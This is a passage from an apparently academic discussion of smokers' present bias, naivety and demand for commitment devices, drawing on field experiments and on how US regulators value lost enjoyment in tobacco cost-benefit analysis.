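Only the naive smoker has the wrong expectation about quitting, and only the sophisticated present-biased smoker wants the deposit. Refusing a deposit is harder to interpret, because smokers refuse for different reasons. The hot-mode smoker would relapse in 80% of attempts whatever the penalty, so he would usually lose the money. The smoker in the temptation model refuses because a deposit, like a tax, leaves the temptation in place.

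But both of these smokers would pay to put cigarettes out of reach. For the hot-mode smoker, this would raise the value of an attempt from 0.8 to 8. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) write in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* that theories of present bias, cue-triggered use and temptation all predict that self-aware people will want commitment devices. The prediction holds for devices that remove the cigarettes, but not always for devices that only penalise smoking.

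The last column distinguishes temptation from uncertainty. The smoker who finds withdrawal easy in 15% of attempts expects to gain 0.5 from trying to quit, but would expect to lose 3.75 if forced to finish even when withdrawal was hard. This smoker therefore wants to keep the option of abandoning the attempt, whereas the sophisticated smoker would pay to remove it.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, used the same contrast to study why people who say they value privacy give away their data for so little. In an online experiment that put prices on precommitment and flexibility, more people chose flexibility. Cofone concludes that people were responding to uncertainty about the risks rather than giving in to temptation. Among smokers, the same result could also reflect naivety, because naive smokers see no use for precommitment and would prefer flexibility if they were even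 slightly uncertain about withdrawal.

### Paying smokers to forecast and to abstain

Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019) designed the field experiment in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* to measure present bias, naivety about it, and projection bias in the same people. People with projection bias expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones, as hungry shoppers do when they buy too much food.

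The study followed 397 American smokers for 12 weeks. They smoked about 15 cigarettes a day on average, and 86% regretted having started. They were better educated and better off than American smokers in general, and about two-thirds were women.

Each participant could earn between $10 and $400 for not smoking during one randomly chosen week of the first month, and again during one week of the third month. In the second month, a randomly chosen two-thirds of participants also received $20 for every week without smoking, with a one-in-four chance of $100 instead.

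Participants reported each week whether they had smoked, and had to pass a saliva test to collect a payment for abstaining. The researchers used random checks and two weekly lotteries that rewarded honest reports, rather than testing everyone every week. Nearly everyone (98%) admitted to smoking in at least one week, which suggests they did not expect to get away with lying.

On three occasions, participants also chose between payments for a future week. For example, they might choose between $100 if they did not smoke that week and $40 whatever they did. Three or four such choices showed roughly how much the conditional payment was worth to them. Someone who values a conditional $100 at $50 seems to expect about a 50% chance of abstaining. In each session, the researchers honoured one randomly selected choice for one participant. This gave participants some reason to answer carefully, but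 each had only about a 1 in 400 chance of being selected.

These forecasts exceeded actual abstinence by 39 percentage points on average, partly because participants were often forecasting weeks with larger payments than most of them later received. After adjusting for this, Chaloupka and colleagues still found a gap of about 29 points in weeks without payment, and the gap grew by about 4 points for each additional $100.

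Participants also stated their chance of abstaining directly, and at the start they put it at 50% to 60%. Two months later they still put it above 35%, although no more than 20% of them had abstained in any week. Of the smokers in the table, only the naive one overestimates the chance of abstaining like this.

The Philippine smokers studied by Giné and colleagues were similarly optimistic. About 55% of the control group said they would quit within six months. A year later, between 9% and 15% passed a surprise urine test, depending on how the researchers counted people who did not take it. Passing the test is a stricter standard than quitting within six months, because some of the others may have quit for a while and relapsed.

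### From valuations to biases

To measure how much smokers want to quit, Chaloupka and colleagues used the difference between what a payment was worth to people and what they expected to collect. Over-optimism alone does not show how strong that desire is.

A smoker might expect a 20% chance of abstaining without payment and a 30% chance if offered $100 for abstaining. The expected winnings are $30. The offer changes the smoker's behavior in the extra 10% of cases, when abstaining is unpleasant enough that the smoker would do it only for the money.

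If the smoker trusts their own future judgement, abstaining in those cases is worth between −$100 and $0 before the payment, or about −$50 on average. This lowers the offer's value by about $5, to $25. If the smoker instead expects their future self to undervalue quitting by $200, abstaining in the same cases is worth about $150 on average by their present judgement, so the offer is worth $45. Someone who values the offer at more than its expected winnings is treating it as a commitment device.

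In the model, *b* is the long-run benefit of a week's abstinence as the smoker sees it, and the disutility of withdrawal varies from week to week, averaging 8.88. The smoker's behavior depends on β × *b*, and the smoker's forecast depends on the β they believe they have, multiplied by *b*. The value of commitment shows *b*. Comparing behavior, forecasts and the value of commitment gives both the bias and the smoker's awareness of it.

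| | Benefit of abstaining | Chance of abstaining in a week |
|---|---|---|
| What the smoker does | 0.67 × 8.78 = 5.9 | 5% |
| What the smoker expects to do | 0.85 × 8.78 = 7.5 | 20% |
| What the smoker would do without present bias | 8.8 | 48% |

The average participant was therefore present-biased (β = 0.67) and partly aware of it (believed β = 0.85). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014). But the estimate of believed β is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.01, so complete naivety (believed β = 1) is hard to rule out, although the paper reports doing so.

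These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Chaloupka and colleagues assume that smokers know how bad withdrawal tends to be, and they attribute every forecasting error to naivety about present bias. But a smoker who underestimated withdrawal symptoms would also forecast too much abstinence, and the researchers acknowledge that the two mistakes are generally impossible to separate.

The model also has no "hot mode," in which a craving overrides the smoker's weighing of costs and benefits. Payments had so little effect on smoking that the model estimates the average cost of abstaining for a week at about $8,100 and the benefit at about $8,000. But the effect could also be small because smokers ignore a $50 payment during a craving, however much they value quitting.

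The researchers also asked participants to choose between $80 today and $100 in a month, and then between the same sums six months later. The answers to these standard questions had no clear relation to present bias about smoking. The questions were hypothetical, but the result adds to doubts that a bias found in other tasks carries over to smoking.

### Misjudging how abstinence will feel

The payments in the second month still had an effect in the third, when smokers who had received them were 5.8 percentage points more likely than the control group to abstain (p = 0.02). Chaloupka and colleagues estimate that the treatment made a week's abstinence worth about $505 more to these smokers.

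Before the treatment, the same smokers' valuations implied that they expected a gain of only $115. Projection bias would produce such an underestimate, because smokers who are still addicted imagine being just as addicted later. The estimates suggest that smokers failed to anticipate about three-quarters of the change, but the difference between $115 and $505 could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

After the treatment, the smokers' valuations implied that it had made abstinence $76 a week less attractive. Simple projection bias cannot explain this, since the change had already happened. They may have been in withdrawal and expected it to last, or they may have expected to abstain in the second month, failed, and sensibly lowered their forecasts. But the estimates suggest that they lowered them too far (p = 0.036). If so, a smoker can be too optimistic before an attempt and too pessimistic after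 it, so neither forecast is a reliable guide to what quitting would be like.

*Estimating Biased Beliefs in Smoking Cessation* (2018), an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, reports a similar pattern but classes 55% of participants as naive about self-control, whereas the 2019 paper classes 80% as at least somewhat naive. The estimates of average bias may therefore be more reliable than the estimates of how many people are biased. The economist Matthew Levy, who worked on the project, still lists the study as a working paper in a CV that includes publications from 2023.

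### Whether smoking makes these smokers worse off

The experiment's best-known figure, a loss of about $400 a week from smoking, depends on which of the smoker's preferences we use. Smoking this week is worth $2,726 more than abstaining to a present-biased smoker, but only $91 more without present bias. It becomes a loss of $414 only when Chaloupka and colleagues add the $505 by which the treatment made abstinence more attractive. The loss therefore applies to the tastes smokers would have if they were less addicted, not to their long-run preferences while addicted.

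The $414 estimate is also very uncertain. It is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.34), and neither is the effect of money on smoking, which is used to convert utility into dollars. If that effect were at the upper end of its 95% interval, the same loss of utility would be worth about $150.

But $414 could be too low. It reflects only a month of treatment, during which many people kept smoking, and it is based on the benefits of abstinence as smokers perceive them. A smoker who underestimates the danger to their health would lose more.

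### Smokers who put their own money at risk

In a trial, Giné and colleagues offered ordinary smokers in the Philippines a commitment device. Bank staff approached people in the street and invited a random selection to open a six-month savings account. Clients who passed a urine test for nicotine after the six months got their money back without interest. The bank gave the other clients' deposits to charity.

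Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11%) opened one. By the end, the average balance was about 550 pesos ($11), or about a fifth of an average monthly income. At the article's baseline figure of 99 pesos a week, this equals about six weeks' spending on cigarettes, not the six months the article states.

Two-thirds of the clients failed the test. A fully sophisticated smoker would not put down a deposit that was too small to work, but a partly naive one might. Suppose H is 18.5 and β is 0.67, but the smoker believes β is 0.85. At step 2, the smoker expects a value of 15.7 (0.85 × 18.5), just short of the 16 needed to go through with withdrawal, so a deposit of 0.3 looks sufficient. The real shortfall is 3.6, so the smoker relapses and loses the deposit. The clients who failed had saved much less than those who passed, about 280 pesos against 1,080, but some of them may have stopped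 paying in because they had already relapsed.

People who said they avoided situations that made them want to smoke were more likely to open an account, which suggests some self-awareness. So were people who expected to quit within six months, which could mean motivation or over-optimism. One man told an interviewer he had joined mainly to save for his sick wife's medicine. A woman who worked in a bar, where customers kept offering her cigarettes, said the fear of losing her savings had helped her resist. She relapsed some time after getting the money back. Her story fits present bias better than a hot mode in which penalties make no difference.

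Being offered the account raised the share of people who passed a surprise test after a year by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Use of the account cannot explain all of this increase, because only 21 of the 83 clients passed the test, which is 2.7% of everyone offered an account. Even if none of those 21 would have quit otherwise, they would account for a rise of only 2.7 points. The offer may also have encouraged people who turned it down, or chance may have inflated the result.

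*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared deposits with rewards among CVS Caremark employees and their friends and relatives in the United States. The reward programmes offered about $800 for quitting. To join the deposit programmes, smokers had to put up $150 of their own money, which they would get back with a further $650 if they quit.

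Far more people accepted rewards than deposits, so the reward programmes produced more quitting overall. But Halpern and colleagues estimate that among the 13.7% of smokers who would have accepted either, deposits raised the six-month abstinence rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did. The 95% interval is wide, from 3.1 to 22.8 points. The prospect of losing money seems to have influenced whether these smokers relapsed.

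In a newer trial, Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021) tried to make deposits more appealing by using money that smokers had not yet earned. *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation* covers 311 smokers on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some could agree at the start to deposit any future rewards for quitting, and 26 of 59 (44%) did. Others could decide only after earning a reward. Six earned one, and none of them made a deposit.

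Present bias would produce this pattern, since people find it easier to give up money before it is in their hands. But the six had already quit for the time being and may have thought they no longer needed help. Agreeing in advance also carried little risk, because anyone who never quit would lose nothing. The trial was too small to show whether deposits helped. Anderson and colleagues had planned to recruit 1,500 people, and only three participants had a confirmed success after a year.

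### What low take-up says about naivety

Naivety can explain why so few smokers opened the Philippine deposit accounts, which paid no interest and so offered nothing to a person who felt sure of quitting anyway. It explains less well why so few accepted deposits in the American trial. A smoker who cared only about the average payoff should have accepted if the chance of success was above 19%, the point at which the expected gain (0.19 × $650) roughly equals the expected loss (0.81 × $150). Smokers as confident as those in the study by Chaloupka and colleagues should therefore have been eager to sign up.

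Perhaps the American smokers were less confident than that, and a smoker who correctly put their chance of success at 10% was right to refuse. They may also have lacked $150 to spare, distrusted the programme, or disliked the thought of losing their own money. To interpret a refusal, the observer also needs to know the smoker's own forecast of success.

Smokers can also accept a commitment contract they don't want. Chaloupka and colleagues cite work by Carrera and colleagues showing that random error explains much of the demand for these contracts. Under the softmax rule, if every smoker thought a contract was 2.1 units worse than no contract, 11% would still accept it at α = 1. That equals the take-up rate in the Philippines, though none of these smokers would want commitment.

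Error is unlikely to explain all the sign-ups, because clients differed from other smokers in their plans and habits. But those differences explained only about 10% of the variation in who signed up. Researchers could test for error by offering some smokers the opposite contract, with a penalty for quitting. If nearly as many people accepted it as accepted the original, most of the apparent demand for commitment would be error.

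Varying the size of a payment also helps separate the models. Chaloupka and colleagues could see how each person's valuation changed between $10 and $400, instead of relying on a single yes-or-no answer. They still had to assume a particular pattern of errors, but they did not count every acceptance as a wish for self-control.

### Happiness after quitting

Smokers who succeed in quitting are not a random sample of those who try, so their becoming happier doesn't by itself show that they had wanted to quit all along. They may have had milder withdrawal or more support. Someone who quits after finding a better job may be happier because of the job.

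A trial that offers help at random avoids this problem, but it would have to be very large. Suppose an offer raises the quit rate by 5 percentage points, as in the Philippines, and quitting adds half a point to life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The offer would raise average satisfaction by only 0.025 points. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need about 100,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

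Cigarette taxes offer a larger natural experiment. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) compares happiness surveys with changes in cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada. Because a tax can change who smokes, the paper studies people whose characteristics made them likely to smoke rather than actual smokers. These people became happier relative to others when taxes rose.

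This result is a problem for the theory of rational addiction, in which a tax makes smokers poorer without helping them control themselves, and for Gul and Pesendorfer's model, in which such a tax can never help the smoker. Present bias predicts the result more easily. But likely smokers often live with other smokers, and may have benefited from cleaner air at home. Happiness is also only one of the things people value, so a smoker could be happier after quitting and still sincerely think quitting was not worth it.

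### What the smoker with six failed attempts might answer

If the smoker in the running example had the average biases from the experiment (β = 0.67 and a believed β of 0.85) and made no random slips, they would try to quit and then relapse only if H were between 18.8 and 23.9. With a lower H, the smoker would foresee the relapse and not try, and with a higher H they would succeed. With α = 1, the record fits best when H is about 19.3, and is then about eight times as probable as under optimal choice. H would still exceed the full cost of quitting, which is 17, but by much less than for the fully naive smoker, whose H was between 27 and 32.

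The average participant was closer to indifference. If we rescale the experiment's figures so that the burden of withdrawal is 16, the benefit of abstaining is 15.8. But someone who has set six quit dates is probably not average. Chaloupka and colleagues compared participants who planned to quit within a year with those who did not. Their regression implies that the planners forecast about 59% abstinence and achieved 15%, while the others forecast 41% and achieved 9%. The paper's text describes the planners as less over-optimistic, but these figures imply the opposite.

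Average biases cannot show which model fits this smoker, because the experiment assumed present bias in order to measure it. The observer would do better to ask for a forecast before each attempt. Suppose the smoker predicts success all six times, and that people who expect to succeed predict success 90% of the time, while people who expect to relapse predict it 40% of the time, out of politeness. If the six answers are independent, they favour the naive model by about 130 to 1 over the reversed model, in which cues make a contented smoker buy patches. But a polite person is probably polite every time, so six answers would be worth little more than one, and the ratio would be only about 2.25 to 1. Since the reversed model fitted the original record better (by 11 to 4.5), the two models would end up about level.

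A choice between $100 for abstaining and a guaranteed $40 would be more informative, as long as the smoker made it on an ordinary day, before any cue had prompted an attempt to quit. A contented smoker who said they wanted to quit only to be polite would take the $40.

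## Counting smokers' preferences in tobacco regulation

Regulators have to put a value on quitting without questioning each smoker. American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of any major rule. A rule that makes people quit improves their health, but it may also have a large cost, depending on how the agency interprets the smoking it prevents. For this purpose, a smoker's true preference is the value of smoking that the agency accepts as a measure of the smoker's welfare.

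### Lost enjoyment as a cost

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $6, gives $40 worth of enjoyment and does $30 worth of damage to the smoker's health. A smoker who takes both effects into account would pay up to $10 for the pack and so gets a surplus of $4. A rule that stops the purchase prevents the $30 of damage and saves the $6 price, but it also takes away the $40 of enjoyment, leaving the smoker $4 worse off.

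Agencies have usually started from the health gain and subtracted an "offset" for lost enjoyment. After allowing for the money saved, the offset here is $34, or 113% of the health gain. For fully informed smokers who choose optimally, the offset is never below 100%, because they would already have given up any pack that was not worth its price and its harm. Levy, Norton and Smith (2016) point out in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that no tax can make such smokers better off, at least if we ignore the effects on other people.

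### The warning labels of 2011

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed restricting minors' access to cigarettes in 1995, it avoided the question by counting no lost enjoyment, on the grounds that adults could still smoke as they liked. In 2010 it proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packets and set the offset at 50%. Levy and colleagues recount that nobody liked this figure. Health charities thought it improper to subtract anything, and an expert hired by the tobacco industry called the method arbitrary. The economist Frank Chaloupka wanted an offset of no more than 10%. Kip Viscusi, an economist paid by tobacco companies for his comment, replied that smokers know the risks and may even overestimate them.

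In its final analysis in 2011, FDA used offsets from 10% to 93%. It also estimated the net benefit of quitting from what smokers would pay for help to quit. This second method produced a much smaller benefit, below FDA's highest estimate of the rule's cost. Whether the warnings passed the cost-benefit test could therefore depend on how FDA valued lost enjoyment.

The second method would give the wrong answer for the smoker in the running example. If the smoker is naive, with k = 1 and H = 28, quitting has a net value of 11. But a naive smoker expects every attempt to succeed, and so would pay nothing for a programme that only makes success more likely, just as a contented smoker would pay nothing.

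An appeals court rejected the warnings in 2012 because FDA had not shown that they would reduce smoking, so the judges never had to consider the offset. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*, another appeals court upheld the delay of a later rule with 11 warnings because FDA had probably exceeded its authority by adding two new ones.

The FDA used offsets of 67% to 84% in 2014, when it proposed extending its regulation to cigars and e-cigarettes. It dropped them in the final version in 2016 and calculated only how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs.

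### Estimating the loss from other smokers' choices

The government economists Ashley, Nardinelli and Lavaty defended using offsets of 10% to 90%. Chaloupka, Gruber and Warner replied in 2015 that the FDA should subtract nothing, because most smokers start as minors and later regret it.

FDA's parent department commissioned guidance that took a position between the two. Cutler, Jessup and colleagues (2015), in *Valuing Utility Offsets to Regulations Affecting Addictive or Habitual Goods*, agree that few people start smoking after weighing the consequences, but point out that people who wish they had never started can still lose something by stopping, because years of smoking have changed their tastes. People who never start do not acquire the taste, so a rule that deters them from starting takes no enjoyment away from them.

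To measure the loss to existing smokers, Cutler and colleagues looked for smokers whose choices were most likely to be rational. One such group waited at least half an hour after waking before smoking. This group averaged 152 packs a year, against 327 for other smokers. Cutler and colleagues calculated that cigarettes would have to be about $14 a pack cheaper for the first group to smoke as much as the second. In one version of the calculation, the price and health costs total about $85 a pack. The packs that a heavily addicted smoker gives up are then worth about $72 each, or $23,400 a year. The health gain from quitting at 35 is worth about $669,000 over a lifetime.

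If the loss of enjoyment lasts only for the first year, the offset is 3% to 4%. If a quarter of the loss continues for life, the offset is 20% to 25%. By the same arithmetic, if the whole loss continued, the offset would be roughly 80%. The low figures depend more on how soon former smokers stop missing cigarettes than on which smokers count as rational.

Cutler and colleagues think most of them stop fairly soon. They estimate that withdrawal symptoms account for half to three-quarters of the initial loss, and they expect a new rule to persuade mainly people who would miss smoking least. They also report some evidence against this view, from people at risk of Huntington's disease, which usually kills before old age. Among those who had ever smoked, the smoking rate was 69% higher for people who learned they had the disease than for those who learned they did not. People with less to lose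 from smoking seem to find it worth continuing, although the bad news may also make them want a cigarette.

Cutler and colleagues also count failed attempts. They assume that a smoker fails ten times before succeeding, and that each failure is a quarter as unpleasant as quitting for good. At their lowest value for a year of healthy life, $220,000, each failure costs the smoker about $480. Six failures would have cost about $2,900 in discomfort alone. A rule that helped this smoker succeed on the next attempt would also prevent any further failures.

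### The same 100 packs under different models

Levy and colleagues propose to value the change in smoking by what the same person would be willing to pay if fully informed and rational, instead of ignoring lost enjoyment or subtracting a fixed share of the health gain. The bias, *b*, is how much more the person is actually willing to pay for a pack than they would be if fully informed and rational.

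Suppose a rule works like a tax of $3 a pack and leads someone to buy 100 fewer packs a year. Each pack does $30 of harm, the figure Gruber and Köszegi used. If demand is a straight line, the smoker valued the packs given up at an average of $1.50 more than their price, after whatever allowance he or she made for the harm. The table leaves out the tax on packs the smoker still buys, because the government could return that money.

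| How the smoker treats the harm | Harm taken into account, per pack | Enjoyment lost beyond the price, per pack | Offset | Net effect of giving up 100 packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | $30.00 | $31.50 | 105% | −$150 |
| Present bias, β = 0.67 | $20.10 | $21.60 | 72% | +$840 |
| Ignores the harm | $0 | $1.50 | 5% | +$2,850 |

In each row, the offset is the share of the harm that the smoker already takes into account, plus 5 percentage points from the size of the tax. Economists who propose offsets of 10% and 90% may agree about how bad smoking is but disagree about how much of the harm smokers already take into account. A high offset is not an argument against a rule, because the smoker can still gain. With the average bias measured in the American field experiment (β in the second row), the offset is 72% and the smoker gains $840.

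Levy and colleagues give a simpler formula, in which the offset is the tax divided by 2*b*. It gives the 5% in the last row and would give 50% for a tax that exactly cancelled the bias. But the formula sets *b* equal to the entire harm to health, so it fits only smokers who ignore that harm completely. For the present-biased smoker in the table, whose *b* is $9.90, it would give an offset of 15% instead of 72%.

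It is hard to tell which row is right. Levy and colleagues call estimating the demand of a hypothetical unbiased smoker "a tall order", and they know of no test that clearly separates rational from partly rational models of smoking.

### The limit on nicotine

In January 2025, FDA proposed to cap the nicotine in cigarettes at 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco, which it considers too little to sustain addiction in most people. FDA's economic analysis, *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, estimates the benefits at $30.6 trillion over 40 years and the measurable costs at about $58 billion. It reviews published offsets from 5% to 99% but adopts none. Another department had used offsets of 5% to 33% for a rule on smoke-free public housing.

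FDA says it cannot separate the enjoyment of smoking from the relief of an addiction that most smokers acquired when young and now regret. It adds that no reasonable estimate of lost enjoyment would change the result, because the benefits to people exposed to secondhand smoke are worth $1.7 trillion on their own.

This is right for every published offset. About $29 trillion of the benefits go to people who would otherwise smoke, and even if lost enjoyment offset 99% of that, the rule would easily pass. It would fail only if the offset were above about 106%. But if smokers choose optimally, the offset always exceeds 100%, and it grows with the size of the restriction. A cap that removes ordinary cigarettes from sale is a very large restriction, so FDA's conclusion depends on most smokers not choosing optimally.

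Withdrawal is the only loss to quitters that FDA measures in dollars. It expects 4.3 million people to give up all tobacco in the first year, at a total withdrawal cost of $1.4 billion, or about $330 each. Cutler and colleagues estimated $12,500 to $25,000 for each person who quits. FDA's estimate is much lower partly because it counts symptoms for at most 30 days and leaves out lasting cravings and failed attempts. At $25,000 each, withdrawal would cost about $108 billion and nearly triple the rule's measurable costs, but those costs would still be very small compared with the benefits.

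Smokers would also lose less if they could get nicotine in another form they liked. FDA has since relaxed its regulation of new vapes and nicotine pouches, which could bring hundreds more to market, according to *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026). More substitutes would lower the offset for a cap on nicotine in cigarettes. They would do less for a smoker who had bought patches to quit nicotine altogether.

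### Long-run preferences

An agency needs a standard for what a smoker really prefers before it can call part of the smoker's demand a bias. Gruber and Köszegi use the long-run criterion, which gives the present no extra weight. Suppose a rule makes the smoker in the running example go through withdrawal without buying patches. By this criterion, the rule is worth H − 16 to the smoker, so a naive smoker with H = 28 gains 12 and a contented smoker with H = 10 loses 6.

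This criterion is attractive because it matches the plans people make when nothing is at stake that day. It does not always favour quitting, since the average participant in the field experiment valued smoking slightly more than abstaining even without present bias. An agency also needs a value for H before it can apply the criterion. The six failed attempts fit both H = 28 and H = 10, so the agency must first choose a model of the smoker.

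### Letting choices decide

In their work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel treated the "cold" mode as the measure of welfare. They later proposed a criterion that does not require an agency to find a smoker's true preference. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose the naive smoker with k = 1 and H = 28 could make a binding choice between quitting without patches and smoking. The smoker would choose to quit if asked ten steps ahead, but would choose to smoke if asked on the day, so neither option is better by this criterion. Ignoring random slips, quitting is better only if H is above 32, and smoking is better only if H is below 16. The criterion does not rank the two options for anyone in between, including all the naive smokers with k = 1 who try to quit and fail.

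Leaving quitting and smoking unranked is a fair description of a divided smoker's preferences, but an agency still has to approve or reject the rule. Bernheim and Rangel allow the agency to disregard choices a person made while misunderstanding the options, if there is independent evidence of the misunderstanding. If craving distorts a smoker's forecast of pleasure, the agency can disregard the relapses and treat quitting as the better option. If a frightening advertisement misled the smoker about the risks, it can disregard the decision to quit instead. The agency then has to judge which choices to trust, and research on memory, attention and craving can help.

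### Whether there is a rational smoker inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the search for unbiased preferences. They argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and assume that removing the shell's errors will reveal the agent's preferences. But psychology gives no account of such an agent, and perfect reasoning would not by itself determine how much anyone should want a cigarette.

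Levy and colleagues' unbiased demand curve is clearly open to this objection, because it describes purchases that nobody has made. Cutler and colleagues used real people as their standard, including university graduates aged 30 to 45. But graduates may smoke less because they are richer or more patient, or because their friends don't smoke, and none of these reasons shows what a less educated smoker would want without a bias. The FDA mentions that Levy and colleagues have raised a similar doubt about using age and education.

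The objection is strongest against treating impatience as an error. If we correct only the naivety of the smoker with H = 28, the smoker foresees the relapse and stops buying patches. To conclude that this person should quit, we must also remove the extra weight they put on the present, and no fact or rule of logic shows that this weight is a mistake. But we can call the naivety an error without imagining a rational agent inside the smoker, because someone who has predicted success six times and failed each time has a false belief.

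### Taking the smoker's choices as they are

Gul and Pesendorfer (2008) defend the traditional approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that economists use "welfare" to mean what people choose, and that helping people choose differently is a job for therapists. In their own theory of temptation, a ban can still help a smoker, but the evidence that it does has to be a choice, such as paying to keep cigarettes out of reach.

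Others defend actual choice on grounds of liberty. Sugden argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. By this standard, cigarettes and patches should both stay on sale to the smoker in the running example, who used cigarettes on all ten occasions and patches on six. Clinics should also be free to offer a deposit to anyone who wants one. The nicotine cap would be a loss whether H is 10 or 28, because it would take away an option that this smoker keeps using.

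Under this approach, the agency does not have to estimate H, but it does very little for the naive smoker, who would turn down the deposit. An adult's choice to smoke is also partly the result of how cigarettes were designed. A federal court found that the major American cigarette companies had designed their products to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, and 87% of smokers first tried a cigarette by age 18. A defender of liberty can accept these facts as a reason to keep cigarettes away from minors, as FDA tried to do in 1995, and still oppose a cap that also applies to a 60-year-old smoker.
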